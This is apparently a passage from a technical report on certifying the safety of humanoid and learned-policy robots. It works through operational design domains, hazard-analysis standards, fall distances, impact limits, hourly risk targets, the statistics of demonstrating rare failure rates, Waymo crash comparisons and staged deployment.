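The rules for warehouses and homes both depend on the robot's intended use, which its maker has to write down before anyone can judge whether the robot is safe. The car industry's format for this, the operational design domain, works for robots if somebody can check each condition on site. For example, anyone with a cheap light meter can check for 150 lux at floor level, but "good lighting" is too vague to check. A first version for the example robot might look like this, with illustrative figures.

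| Condition | Inside the domain | Outside it | Who or what checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Dry, level concrete with joints up to 10 mm | Wet patches, loose plastic film, stairs, dock edges | Site map for fixed features, staff for spills |
| Lighting | 150 to 1,000 lux at floor level | Emergency lighting, low sun through a dock door | Light sensor on the robot |
| People | Adults trained to work near the robot | Children, unescorted visitors | Access control at the doors |
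| Tasks | Lifting, carrying and setting down totes; pushing a trolley | Handing things to people, climbing, holding a ladder | Task list in the robot's software |
| Objects | Closed totes up to 20 kg | Open liquids, glass, blades, acids | Barcode, and weight on lifting |
| Instructions | Requests from logged-in staff that match a listed task | Everything else | Software that screens each request before the VLA acts |

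The last column divides the work between the maker and the owner. A camera may not detect a thin film of water, so the owner has to promise to mop up spills in the warehouse. The maker also has to decide what the robot does when a condition stops holding. If the lights fail while the robot is halfway down an aisle with a full tote, the robot is outside its domain but still standing, and it needs a planned way to finish safely.

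The instructions row has to cover ambiguous requests. A worker who says "clear the aisle" may mean the totes, a parked pallet truck or the people. The maker can have the robot accept only requests that match a listed task, which keeps the domain finite but gives up much of what customers pay for in a VLA.

A draft scale already exists for the people row. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) presents the findings of a study group at IEEE, the engineers' professional body. It suggests five levels of interaction: none, other robots only, trained people, untrained people, and vulnerable people such as children and patients. The example robot is at the third level, but would be at the fifth in a family home. The study group had more than 60 members, and one of its more heavily debated questions was how to classify humanoids (Oitzman, 2025, *IEEE study group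 publishes framework for humanoid standards*). The group recommended that standards bodies classify all robots by what they can do and where they work, without defining "humanoid".

### The trouble with a general-purpose robot

An aircraft's designers know its functions before they start designing it. It must produce thrust, control pitch, keep the cabin pressurized and so on, and that list hardly changes over thirty years of service. The pilots handle the open-ended parts of a flight. Driving can also be divided into following a lane, merging, turning and parking. There is no such list for household chores. They include emptying a dishwasher, where the robot has to handle knives, and making a bed, where a baby may be lying.

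The number of combinations also grows quickly. With twenty tasks, fifty kinds of object, ten mixtures of floor and light, and five kinds of bystander, testing each combination once would take 50,000 trials. Prather and Keller concede that nobody could write test methods for every possible combination. They add that nobody has proved that a humanoid that does well on a fixed set of tests will do well in real work, though they expect test and work performance to be correlated.

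Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, thinks a narrower domain would defeat the purpose of a home robot. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that homes normally have children, visitors, pets and clutter, so a robot that is safe only in standard rooms with healthy adults is not really a domestic humanoid. He is right about a robot sold to do everything, but a first product could do much less and still sell, as robot vacuum cleaners do. For example, a maker could offer a robot that folds laundry at a table and stays still while a child is in the room.

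### Approving tasks, places or limits

An authority could deal with the open-ended job in three ways.

A certifier could approve a list of tasks. The evidence would be fairly direct, because the maker can test the robot on each task many times, including with pushes and awkward loads, against a pass mark. Prather and Keller regard this as an accessible first step. However, a result for one task does not transfer to another, so the maker needs new evidence whenever a customer wants a new task. Prather and Keller also distinguish between showing that a robot can do a task safely and guaranteeing that it will.

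A certifier could approve the robot for a kind of place, such as warehouses closed to the public, where the owner can control the floor, the lighting and who comes in. ISO 25785-1, the draft standard for balancing robots, already works this way. Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, supports separate treatment because the main risks differ: stability and lifting in a warehouse, trust and physical contact in elder care, unpredictable crowds in public. A member of the committee behind ISO 10218 says in ELE Times that only an application can be collaborative, not a robot, since almost any robot can work near people with the right equipment around it. But approving a robot by place leaves its work largely unspecified, so a robot that carries closed totes and one that carries trays of box cutters could share the same approval.

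Or it could approve limits on force and speed that hold whatever the robot is doing. This is the most attractive option for a learned policy, because nobody has to predict what the policy will do, and a simple separate system can enforce the limits. But a robot can stay within them and still put a plastic bowl on a hot hob or hand a toddler scissors. A legged robot that is falling over also can't keep to a speed limit.

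It would probably be best to limit force and speed everywhere, use approval by place to decide who may be nearby, and have the maker individually demonstrate any task that could cause serious harm even within those limits. For the example robot, one such task might be lifting totes above head height.

### Three ways to look for hazards

After describing the domain, the maker can look for what might go wrong inside it. Aviation, the car industry and machine building each have a procedure for this. Engineers can see how the procedures differ by applying all three to the same event, the example robot falling towards a worker.

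In a functional hazard assessment, aviation engineers list everything the aircraft has to do and how each function could fail. A function might stop, operate when it should not, or give a wrong output, with or without a warning to the crew. The engineers record the effect in each phase of flight and grade it as having no safety effect, or as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The grade determines how rare the failure must be. For the robot, staying upright is a function, and falling beside a picker is a failure condition. On the airliner scale this would rank only as hazardous, the second-worst grade, because "catastrophic" normally means multiple deaths, so a robot maker would have to redraw the scale. The assessment can begin before there is any hardware, but it needs a complete list of functions, which a general-purpose robot doesn't have.

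Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, car engineers pair each malfunction with a situation and score the pair for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). S3 means life-threatening or fatal injuries, E4 means the situation takes up more than a tenth of operating time, and C3 means fewer than nine people in ten could avoid the harm. The three scores together determine the integrity level, which runs from A to D, with D calling for the most rigorous development. Pairs with low risk get no level.

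The fall scores S3, and E4 if somebody is within reach of the falling robot more than 10% of the time. Controllability depends on how fast the robot falls. A rigid column 1.8 m tall, tipped five degrees from vertical, takes about 1.3 seconds to hit the floor. A worker who is watching could step aside, but one who is facing the shelves probably could not, so C3 is the prudent score and the result is level D. If the warehouse keeps people out of reach 99% of the time, exposure drops to E2 and the level to B, without any change to the robot. The method is therefore useful for comparing sites, but it is also easy to abuse, because there is hardly any data on how close people come to humanoids at work and an optimistic guess lowers the level.

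Machine builders follow ISO 12100. They first set the limits of the machine, meaning its uses, foreseeable misuse, space needs and lifetime. Then they identify the hazards at each stage of its life, from unpacking to scrapping, and estimate the risks. They reduce those risks in a fixed order, first by changing the design, then by adding guards and protective devices, and last by adding warnings. By examining the machine's whole life, builders find causes of falls that they might well miss with the other two methods. For example, a technician may unhook the robot from its hoist before it is balancing, or a worker may lean on it or shove it to make a funny video.

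The fixed order of remedies is just as useful, because it ranks making the robot lighter above using a better scanner. Prather and Keller mention soft contact points, a low centre of gravity, air bags and overhead gantries as possible measures against falls.

Where protection still depends on the control system, ISO 13849 grades the reliability of each safety function by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Level e is required when the possible injury is serious, people are often exposed to the hazard, and they have little chance of escaping it. Prather and Keller report that ISO 10218 typically requires only level d for the highest-risk functions of industrial robots. A walking robot may therefore need more reliable safety functions than the industrial arms ISO 10218 was written for.

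The maker of the example robot should start with ISO 12100, which fits the risk assessment that European law requires, and borrow from the aviation and automotive methods. Aviation's practice of considering every way a function can fail is useful for the balance system, and to assign the automotive exposure score, the maker must state how often people will actually be close to the robot.

### Harm without a fault

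The aviation and automotive procedures start from a malfunction, so both would miss the hazard of a working robot that mistakes a gloved hand for a parcel. ISO 12100 covers every hazard but has no special technique for such errors. Car makers encountered them in driver-assistance systems, and ISO 21448 covers the harm that results when a sensor or algorithm is not good enough for the situation. It also covers harm from foreseeable misuse.

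Engineers using ISO 21448 sort scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and safe or hazardous. Carrying a closed tote across dry concrete is known and safe. Stepping on stretch film is known and hazardous if the maker has seen a robot slip on it. The maker can then retrain the walking controller or require the warehouse to keep film off the floor.

Nobody can list the unknown hazardous scenarios in advance. One might be a closed tote of loose bottles, well within the weight limit, that all roll to one side as the robot turns. The maker has to search for such cases with varied simulations, odd combinations in the laboratory and supervised trials. Each discovery turns an unknown hazard into a known one that engineers can fix or exclude from the domain. The remaining scenarios are unknown but safe, and testing them takes time without revealing a hazard. Because no amount of testing can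 rule out unknown hazards, the maker aims to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable.

Falls are well suited to an analysis along the lines of ISO 21448. Prather and Keller argue that failures per hour are a poor measure of instability, because a robot can fall with every component working, and whether it keeps its balance depends on what it is doing and on its surroundings. They consider such an analysis necessary for humanoids but note that it is not yet common in robotics.

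### How much distance a worker needs

Distance is the simplest protection against a robot that may fall. A3's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained* lists four ways for robots and people to share a space. The robot can stop while somebody is in its area, let a worker guide it by hand, keep a minimum distance from people, or limit the force of any contact. The last two matter most for a robot that walks around by itself.

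ISO/TS 15066 is the 2016 specification for collaborative robots that ISO 10218 has since absorbed. *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) gives its formula for the minimum distance:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sh is how far the person walks before the robot has stopped. Sr is how far the robot travels before it reacts, and Ss is how far it travels while stopping. C allows for a hand or arm that gets past the sensor before the sensor responds, and the two Z terms cover errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

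Suppose a person walks towards the example robot at 1.6 m/s, a brisk pace that designers assume when the system does not measure people's speed. The robot is walking at 1 m/s, takes 0.2 s to react and then slows steadily to a stop over 0.8 s.

- The person covers 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.8) = 1.6 m.
- The robot covers 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 m before it reacts.
- It covers another ½ × 1 × 0.8 = 0.4 m while slowing down.
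- Intrusion and measurement errors add 0.4 m.

The total is 2.6 m. If anyone comes closer, the robot must make a protective stop, and it can resume once the person has moved away.

This calculation assumes that a stopped robot stays where it is. If the robot falls when it stops, it could land on someone who was 2.6 m away when the stop began. Adding the robot's height of 1.8 m brings the distance to 4.4 m. Prather and Keller describe a similar zone, with a radius equal to the robot's height and a shape that depends on its current velocity, but they offer it as an illustration, not as a recommended requirement.

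The extra distance nearly triples the area of the circle, from 21 square metres at a radius of 2.6 m to 61 at 4.4 m. In an aisle 3 m wide, the larger circle reaches past the racks on both sides, so a picker and a robot could not work at neighbouring shelves. Some falls could require more than 4.4 m. A robot reaching for a high shelf is taller than 1.8 m, and if the fall takes 1.3 s instead of 0.8 s, a person who keeps walking gets another 0.8 m closer.

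The measurement errors may grow too. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) describes a method in which external observer systems built into the robot's workcell monitor people. A humanoid that roams a whole warehouse, by contrast, would normally carry its sensors on a body that sways with each step.

A maker can recover some of the space by making a fall less likely when people are near. Prather and Keller suggest that when somebody approaches, the robot could stand almost motionless with both feet on the ground, in a pose from which it would fall away from the person if the power failed. The smaller distance might then be defensible if the maker can show that the robot gets into this pose in time.

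### What a fall does to the person underneath

The maker of a robot that works within arm's reach of people cannot rely on distance to keep them safe, and so has to consider contact. The limits in ISO/TS 15066 aim to keep any contact below the onset of pain, and they come from two kinds of evidence. The pressure limits are based on a project that University of Mainz researchers finished in 2014 for DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance organisation. They used a machine to press a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66 until it hurt.

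The force limits have a weaker basis. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, say that the limits came from a literature survey and that nobody had verified them on people. This is a fair description of the force limits but not of the pressure limits. Their institutes have proposed replacements based on tests with more than 100 volunteers. In the impact tests, a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kg struck each volunteer at increasing speeds until the person reported pain or the speed reached 1.25 m/s. At that speed, the heavier pendulum carried about 13 J.

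The falling robot is far outside that range. Its centre of mass drops 0.9 m, so the fall releases 130 × 9.81 × 0.9, or about 1,150 J. For the chest, ISO/TS 15066 allows a brief force of 280 N and models the body as a spring with a stiffness of 25 N per millimetre. At that force, the spring stores 280² / (2 × 25,000), or about 1.6 J, and the fall releases some 700 times as much. Most of that energy would go into the floor and the robot's frame, but if only 1% reached the worker's chest, it would still be about seven times the limit. A tall robot may well hit the head first, and the specification does not allow any impact to the head or neck (Fraunhofer IFF, 2019).

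Even an upright robot would have trouble staying within these limits. The specification models a collision as two masses with a spring between them. With 130 kg for the robot and the model's 40 kg for the torso, the limits would allow the robot to bump into a standing worker's chest at no more than about 0.3 m/s, less than a third of its walking speed.

That last figure goes beyond the scope of the specification, whose limits are for arms on fixed or statically stable bases. Prather and Keller warn against treating the limits as generic. The limits apply to contact during planned collaboration, not to a robot running into a bystander, and nobody knows how a humanoid's weight would be distributed over a person's body if it fell on them. The maker can use the limits for the arms while the robot stands at a bench, but has to show that falls are rare and that people are usually too far away to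 be hit.

### Hazards in a home

In a living room, even the smaller distance is hard to keep. A child who runs at the robot at 3 m/s raises the minimum distance from 2.6 m to 4 m, or to 5.8 m if the robot falls when it stops. A lighter robot would help, but not enough. The average humanoid in the Prather and Keller report weighs 66 kg and is 163 cm tall. If its centre of mass is at half its height, it would release about 530 J in a fall. Prather and Keller point out that it could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath. The pain limits do not cover these cases, because the Mainz volunteers were all healthy and aged 18 to 66.

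People at home also react to the robot, and their reactions change what it perceives and does next, as Lee describes in the IEEE Spectrum interview. If a dog chases the robot, for example, the robot may back away towards the stairs. A hazard analysis that assumes people's behaviour is fixed would miss this. Lee adds that the revised ISO 13482, the standard for such robots, acknowledges these hazards but sets no binding criteria or test methods for them.

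Misplaced trust is harder to measure. The study group collected 50 survey responses and interviewed 12 people who were not engineers. Survey respondents most often said that a human shape leads people to overestimate what a robot senses and understands, how reliable it is and how safe it is to stand next to. The sample was small and included many specialists, so it shows what informed people worry about rather than how families behave. Some respondents warned about excessive expectations but then asked for robots that converse like humans, which suggests that knowing about the effect does not prevent it.

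There is less research on the social and ethical questions robots raise than on physical dangers such as collisions. Of the 121 studies that Sárosi (2025) reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, most concentrated on physical safety. In June 2026 IEEE approved a project for a recommended practice on trust between people and robots. The project covers, among other things, designs that inflate expectations or encourage inappropriate attachment, and it excludes industrial robots.

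The practical danger for a maker is that a parent will leave a toddler with the robot for ten minutes because it talks sensibly. No component has failed, and the manual surely forbids it, but ISO 12100 would still count this as foreseeable misuse, so the maker has to plan for it. Families won't train people or lock doors the way a warehouse can. The maker should therefore build the home domain mainly from conditions that the robot can check itself, such as the weight of a load or the presence of a small child, and assume that nobody will read the other conditions.

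## Setting an acceptable risk and working out how much evidence it demands

A hazard analysis produces a list of harmful events, and no design will eliminate all of them. Somebody has to decide how rare each one must be, and the maker then has to show that the robot meets that figure. Aviation, the car industry and machine builders all state these figures as hourly rates in powers of ten. A rate of 10⁻⁶ an hour means once in a million hours, or twice a year across the example fleet.

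| Industry and grade | Target per hour | What the rate counts | Equivalent for the example fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner, major | 10⁻⁵ or less | Each failure condition | At most 20 a year |
| Airliner, hazardous | 10⁻⁷ or less | Each failure condition | At most one in 5 years |
| Airliner, catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ or less | Each failure condition | At most one in 500 years |
| Car, level B or C | 10⁻⁷ or less | Hardware failures that defeat a safety goal | At most one in 5 years |
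| Car, level D | 10⁻⁸ or less | Hardware failures that defeat a safety goal | At most one in 50 years |
| Machine, PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Dangerous failures of one safety function | One in 5 years to two a year |
| Machine, PL e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Dangerous failures of one safety function | One in 50 years to one in 5 |

The training company Sofema Aviation (2024) sets out the European aviation bands. The car figures come from ISO 26262. The chip maker Texas Instruments (2020) lists them as 100 FIT (failures per billion hours) for levels B and C and 10 FIT for level D.

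The best-known figure, 10⁻⁹ per hour, is the share of a larger risk budget given to a single failure condition. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from an objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. It assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and divides by 100 to get 10⁻⁹ for each. If the example robot had only ten such conditions, the same overall budget would allow 10⁻⁸ per hour for each.

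The car and machine figures cover random hardware faults, such as a cracked solder joint or a relay that sticks. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, from In Compliance, defines the automotive figure as the rate of hazards due to random hardware failures. The scope of ISO 26262, as given in BSI's *road vehicles functional safety product development at the hardware level*, excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing has broken. A processor can therefore meet level D while the network running on it misclassifies a crouching picker as a box twice a week. Aviation's bands cover failures more broadly, but engineers do not assign a probability to a software error.

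The maker can therefore properly claim PL d for the circuit that connects a laser scanner to the brakes, but it cannot claim any of these grades for the VLA's judgement. It needs another way to decide how often that judgement can be allowed to hurt somebody.

### Choosing a target

The obvious benchmark is the people who do the job now. In 2023 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3.5 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers, and about 2.4 recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 in private industry. Warehouses had roughly twice that injury rate. A full-time year is 2,000 hours, which gives:

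- deaths: 3.5 / (100,000 × 2,000), or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ an hour
- warehouse injuries: 5 / (100 × 2,000), or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ an hour

At those rates, 2 million hours of human work would bring about 50 injuries a year and one death every 29 years.

But these statistics count injuries that workers suffer, many of them strained backs. Parity for a robot ought to mean matching the harm that a worker does to colleagues, which the statistics do not isolate. If colleagues caused one injury in a hundred, the benchmark would drop to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. Hours are a doubtful unit too, because a robot that takes twice as long to move a tote spends twice as long near people for the same work. Each robot also removes a worker from danger, so even one that injured bystanders at 10⁻⁵ an hour would leave fewer people hurt overall. An owner could use this to justify the higher rate, but the harm would move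 from the person who did the lifting to colleagues who gain nothing from the exchange.

A regulator could instead require the robot to be better than the human average. This standard is easy to explain, and it is how most people discuss robotaxis. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) point out that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it does not make a car "safe". An average can also hide a group that does worse. In their data, Waymo's robotaxis had far fewer crashes overall, but their rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate. That figure is based on only three crashes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so it is compatible with either a large improvement or a serious problem. A warehouse robot could likewise be safer for most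 pickers but more dangerous for those who kneel.

British safety law requires employers to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Engineers call this "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, treats a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of death as about the most a worker should bear, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Over a working year of 2,000 hours, these risks equal 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Unlike a human benchmark, ALARP obliges a maker to add a cheap safety measure even if the robot is already safer than a human. But for a new robot, the maker usually estimates how much risk each measure would remove, and saves money if the estimate is low.

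A fixed limit, such as one serious injury in 10 million robot-hours, is the easiest target to write into an approval. It is somewhat arbitrary, and a maker who has met it has no reason to do more. It also doesn't cap total injuries as the fleet grows. At that rate, the 500 example robots would seriously injure one person every five years, but half a million would injure 200 a year. A strict limit that nobody can measure can also lead makers to rely on calculations like Boeing's estimate for the 787's batteries, which proved wrong once the aircraft was flying.

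A fixed ceiling with ALARP below it would avoid the worst of these problems. For the example robot, 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per robot-hour seems a reasonable ceiling. The ceiling for deaths must be lower. If a picker spent every working hour beside a robot that killed at a rate of 10⁻⁸ an hour, their risk of dying at work would be more than 50% above the national average. At 10⁻⁹, the figure used in aviation, the increase would be about 6%, so that figure is defensible here on the basis of workplace risk alone.

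### The rule of three

Suppose injuries happen independently, at a constant rate of λ an hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). If λ is 3/T, this comes to e⁻³, or about 5%. At any higher rate, T hours would pass without an injury less than 5% of the time, so statisticians use the rule of three, which sets the 95% upper bound on the rate at 3/T after T hours without an injury.

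| Rate to demonstrate | Event-free hours needed | Years for the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 0.15 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 1.5 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 15 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 150 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1,500 |

These are best cases because they assume no injuries. A single injury raises the bound from 3/T to about 4.7/T, so demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁷ takes nearly 24 years instead of 15. A robot whose true rate is exactly 10⁻⁷ has only a 5% chance of completing 30 million hours without an injury. To have a 90% chance, it would have to be about 28 times safer than the target. The same arithmetic applies to laboratory trials, where 300 runs without a failure show only that the robot fails less than 1% of the time.

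The rule assumes the robot stays the same. If the maker retrains the VLA every six months, each version gets a million fleet hours before the next one replaces it. Applied strictly, the rule could not then show that any version's rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is thirty times the ceiling.

Agility's record shows how far the industry is from these numbers. Even if nobody was hurt in its 65,000 hours, they could support a bound no lower than 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ injuries per hour. The example fleet could injure 92 people a year and still be within that bound. Because Agility's robots worked behind barriers, the company may learn something from those hours about how often a Digit falls over, but nothing about what it does when a person walks up to it.

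### Why more testing does not solve it

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, at NASA, argued that no feasible amount of testing could establish the failure rates that aviation wants from life-critical software. They also argued that the popular approach of combining two independently written programs doesn't solve the problem. If each program fails once in 10,000 hours, multiplying the rates implies that they almost never fail together, but only if their failures are independent. Checking independence at such low rates takes as much testing as checking the combined failure rate directly. Two networks trained on similar pictures would probably have the same problem, since both may miss the same unusual scene.

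Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in London, put the problem in terms of belief the same year. Take an assessor who begins with no opinion about the failure rate, and who then sees T hours without a failure. The assessor's probability that the next t hours will also be free of failures is:

T / (T + t)

When t equals T, the probability is one half, so an assessor who knows only that a robot has run for 65,000 hours without a failure should give even odds that it will run for another 65,000 without one. To believe in a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ after a few thousand hours of testing, the assessor must have been nearly convinced of it before the testing began.

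For cars, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the best-known estimate in 2016. They started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars were no worse, a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the company would have to drive 8.8 billion miles. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, applies the same rule to a rounded human death rate and gets about 300 million miles.

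### What Waymo's miles have shown

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, nearly reaching Kalra and Paddock's distance in about ten years. Those miles do not meet their condition, however, because people have died in crashes involving its cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle.

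Most of Waymo's evidence concerns crashes that are more common than fatal ones. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. At intersections, Waymo had 96% fewer crashes that injured anyone, with a confidence interval from 87% to 99%. Across all crash types, it had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, but the interval was wider, from 39% to 99%, because there were so few such crashes.

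These researchers work for Waymo, so the independent IIHS preprint is a useful check. Teoh and colleagues read the companies' crash reports to federal regulators and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower (60% to 75%) than that of human drivers in the same urban areas, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower (68% to 89%). Waymo had no fatal crashes, but this is weak evidence that its cars are less deadly than human drivers. At the human rate, 1.1 fatal crashes would be expected over the same distance, so a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of having none.

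The larger dataset has since narrowed the uncertainty about serious injuries. Waymo's running figures to June 2026 imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even if Waymo was lucky and would normally have had 8 or 9, the reduction would still be around 85%.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put human drivers at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts them at 6.71. Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous, and adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues used police reports from the whole urban area without that allowance. Waymo does much better than humans against either benchmark, but the two human rates differ by a factor of about five for one city,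 and a benchmark for warehouses would be even less certain.

The choice of human drivers for comparison matters too. Koopman notes that Waymo's cars are new, while the average American car is about 12 years old, so some of the benefit may come from newer vehicles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance-claims study over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than even the latest generation of human-driven cars.

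A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans compared Waymo with New York's ride-hail drivers instead, and put Waymo's rate of serious and fatal crashes at 1.5 times theirs. The newsletter Changing Lanes objects that a third of the case rests on one incident. If that means there were only three incidents, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4, so the report does not show that Waymo is worse than professional drivers, though whether it is better also remains unsettled.

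All these studies have limits that a robot maker would recognise. The cars drove in cities with hardly any snow, and the comparisons leave out freeways. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, which lowers the injury rate because they had no occupants to injure. Other robotaxi companies do not publish enough mileage data to calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data. Its results point the same way as Waymo's, but they cannot show how often each type of crash happens.

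If Waymo's cars average 15 mph, their 271.3 million miles amount to about 18 million hours, and 3 serious crashes give a rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, with a 95% upper bound of 4.3 × 10⁻⁷. After six years of public service, Waymo has strong evidence that its serious-injury rate is below the human average, but not enough to demonstrate the ceiling of 10⁻⁷ an hour proposed for the example robot. Comparing two rates is easier than proving a very low one, provided that the difference is large and the human rate is known. Waymo also collected this evidence on public streets, after somebody had already decided to let the cars drive there. It decides whether to release software through a separate safety case and does not treat the crash figures as proof that its cars are safe enough.

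### Counting evidence from before deployment

An assessor usually starts with some opinion of a robot's safety, because the maker will have simulations, laboratory tests and the record of earlier models. Ignoring these seems wasteful, but an optimistic initial opinion can affect the conclusion more than the new evidence does. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood and several colleagues developed in the 2010s, limits this influence. The assessor states only one or two beliefs that the existing evidence can justify, and the method then assumes the least favourable failure rates consistent with them.

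Suppose the assessor is 90% sure, before the robot goes into service, that its rate of serious injury is at most 10⁻⁸ an hour. The least favourable reading is that the rate is exactly 10⁻⁸ if the assessor is right, and just above the 10⁻⁷ ceiling if not. After T hours without an injury, the odds that the robot meets the ceiling are:

(0.9 / 0.1) × e^((10⁻⁷ − 10⁻⁸) × T)

The odds start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence needs 19 to 1. The fleet reaches that after 8.3 million clean hours, or a little over four years instead of 15. The method saves time only when the prior evidence is strong. An assessor who was only 50% sure at the start would need about 33 million hours, more than the rule of three requires with no prior opinion.

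The maker therefore has to justify the 90%, and the evidence for it comes from conditions that differ from the warehouse. Insurers have a similar problem when a robotaxi company enters a new city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* weights past driving evidence when the operating conditions change. Choosing the weight is difficult. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. Waymo's own injury figures show the opposite order, with a 71% reduction in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco. An assessor with the Phoenix record could not have predicted from these numbers whether San Francisco would be better or worse.

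### Starting with a few robots

The maker can also collect the evidence in stages. It might run 20 robots for a year while people stay at least 4.4 m away, then 100 robots at 2.6 m in one well-run warehouse, and only then the whole fleet. Suppose the robot seriously injures people at a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour, a hundred times the ceiling. The first 20 robots would be expected to seriously injure 0.8 people in their year, while the full fleet would injure 20.

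Waymo grew roughly this way. It drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024, and it started with similarly low mileage in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

Staging limits how many people the robots can hurt before the maker finds out and stops, but it does not make an injury along the way less likely. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assessor whose only evidence is 80,000 hours without an event should put the chance of reaching 3 million hours without one at 2.7%, however many stages the maker uses. The evidence from each stage also covers only the conditions of that stage. A year at 4.4 m provides good evidence about falls but poor evidence about a robot working an arm's length from a picker.

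A schedule like this is only useful if the maker keeps to it. Claims Journal reports that Agility has about $300 million in multiyear orders and lost $140 million on operations in 2025. Both give it strong reasons to expand quickly. Koopman worries about the same pressure on Waymo and cites its former rival Cruise as a warning. Cruise ended driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. An authority could write the stages into the approval, so that the maker needs permission to move to the next one. It should also ask whether the pickers in the first warehouse had any choice about taking part.

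### Counting near misses

Many serious injuries begin with a more common kind of event. These precursors include protective stops, stumbles and falls that hit nobody. If one fall in a thousand seriously injured somebody, a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ serious injuries an hour would correspond to 10⁻⁴ falls an hour. The example fleet could demonstrate that rate in five and a half days by running for 30,000 hours without a fall.

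The result then depends on the figure of one in a thousand. Safety managers have used fixed ratios of minor to serious accidents since the 1930s, but a ratio that holds for people may not apply to machines. In the IIHS data, 37% of human drivers' crashes involved an injury, compared with 22% of Waymo's. Some of the difference arises because Waymo's cars are sometimes empty. Waymo also avoids some kinds of crash much better than others. It had 91% fewer crashes in which it hit the car ahead, but only 40% fewer in which another vehicle hit it from behind. The interval for the 40% figure just includes zero.

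A more careful maker would split the ratio into parts and measure each one. Suppose the robot falls once in 10,000 hours, somebody is within reach 1% of the time, and one in ten falls with somebody in reach causes a serious injury. Multiplying the three gives 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour, exactly the ceiling. Within months, the maker can count the falls, use the robot's own sensors to estimate how close people are, and study the impacts with crash-test dummies.

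This multiplication assumes that falls are no more likely when somebody is close, which is the weakness Butler and Finelli found in duplicated software. Falls may well be more likely then, since people make the robot brake, turn sharply and step around them. If a fall is ten times as likely with somebody in reach, the injury rate is 10⁻⁶, ten times the target. The maker therefore has to measure how often the robot falls near people. The robot spends only 1% of its time near them, so the fleet would get 20,000 such hours in a year. If it had no falls in those hours, that would show that falls near people happen less than 1.5 times in 10,000 hours, low enough to rule out the tenfold increase.

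## Assuring the parts of the robot that were learned from data

Aviation engineers assign no probability to software errors, so they control how people specify, write and check the software, under a standard called DO-178C. RTCA, an American standards body, published it in 2011, and EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, issues the same text as ED-12C.

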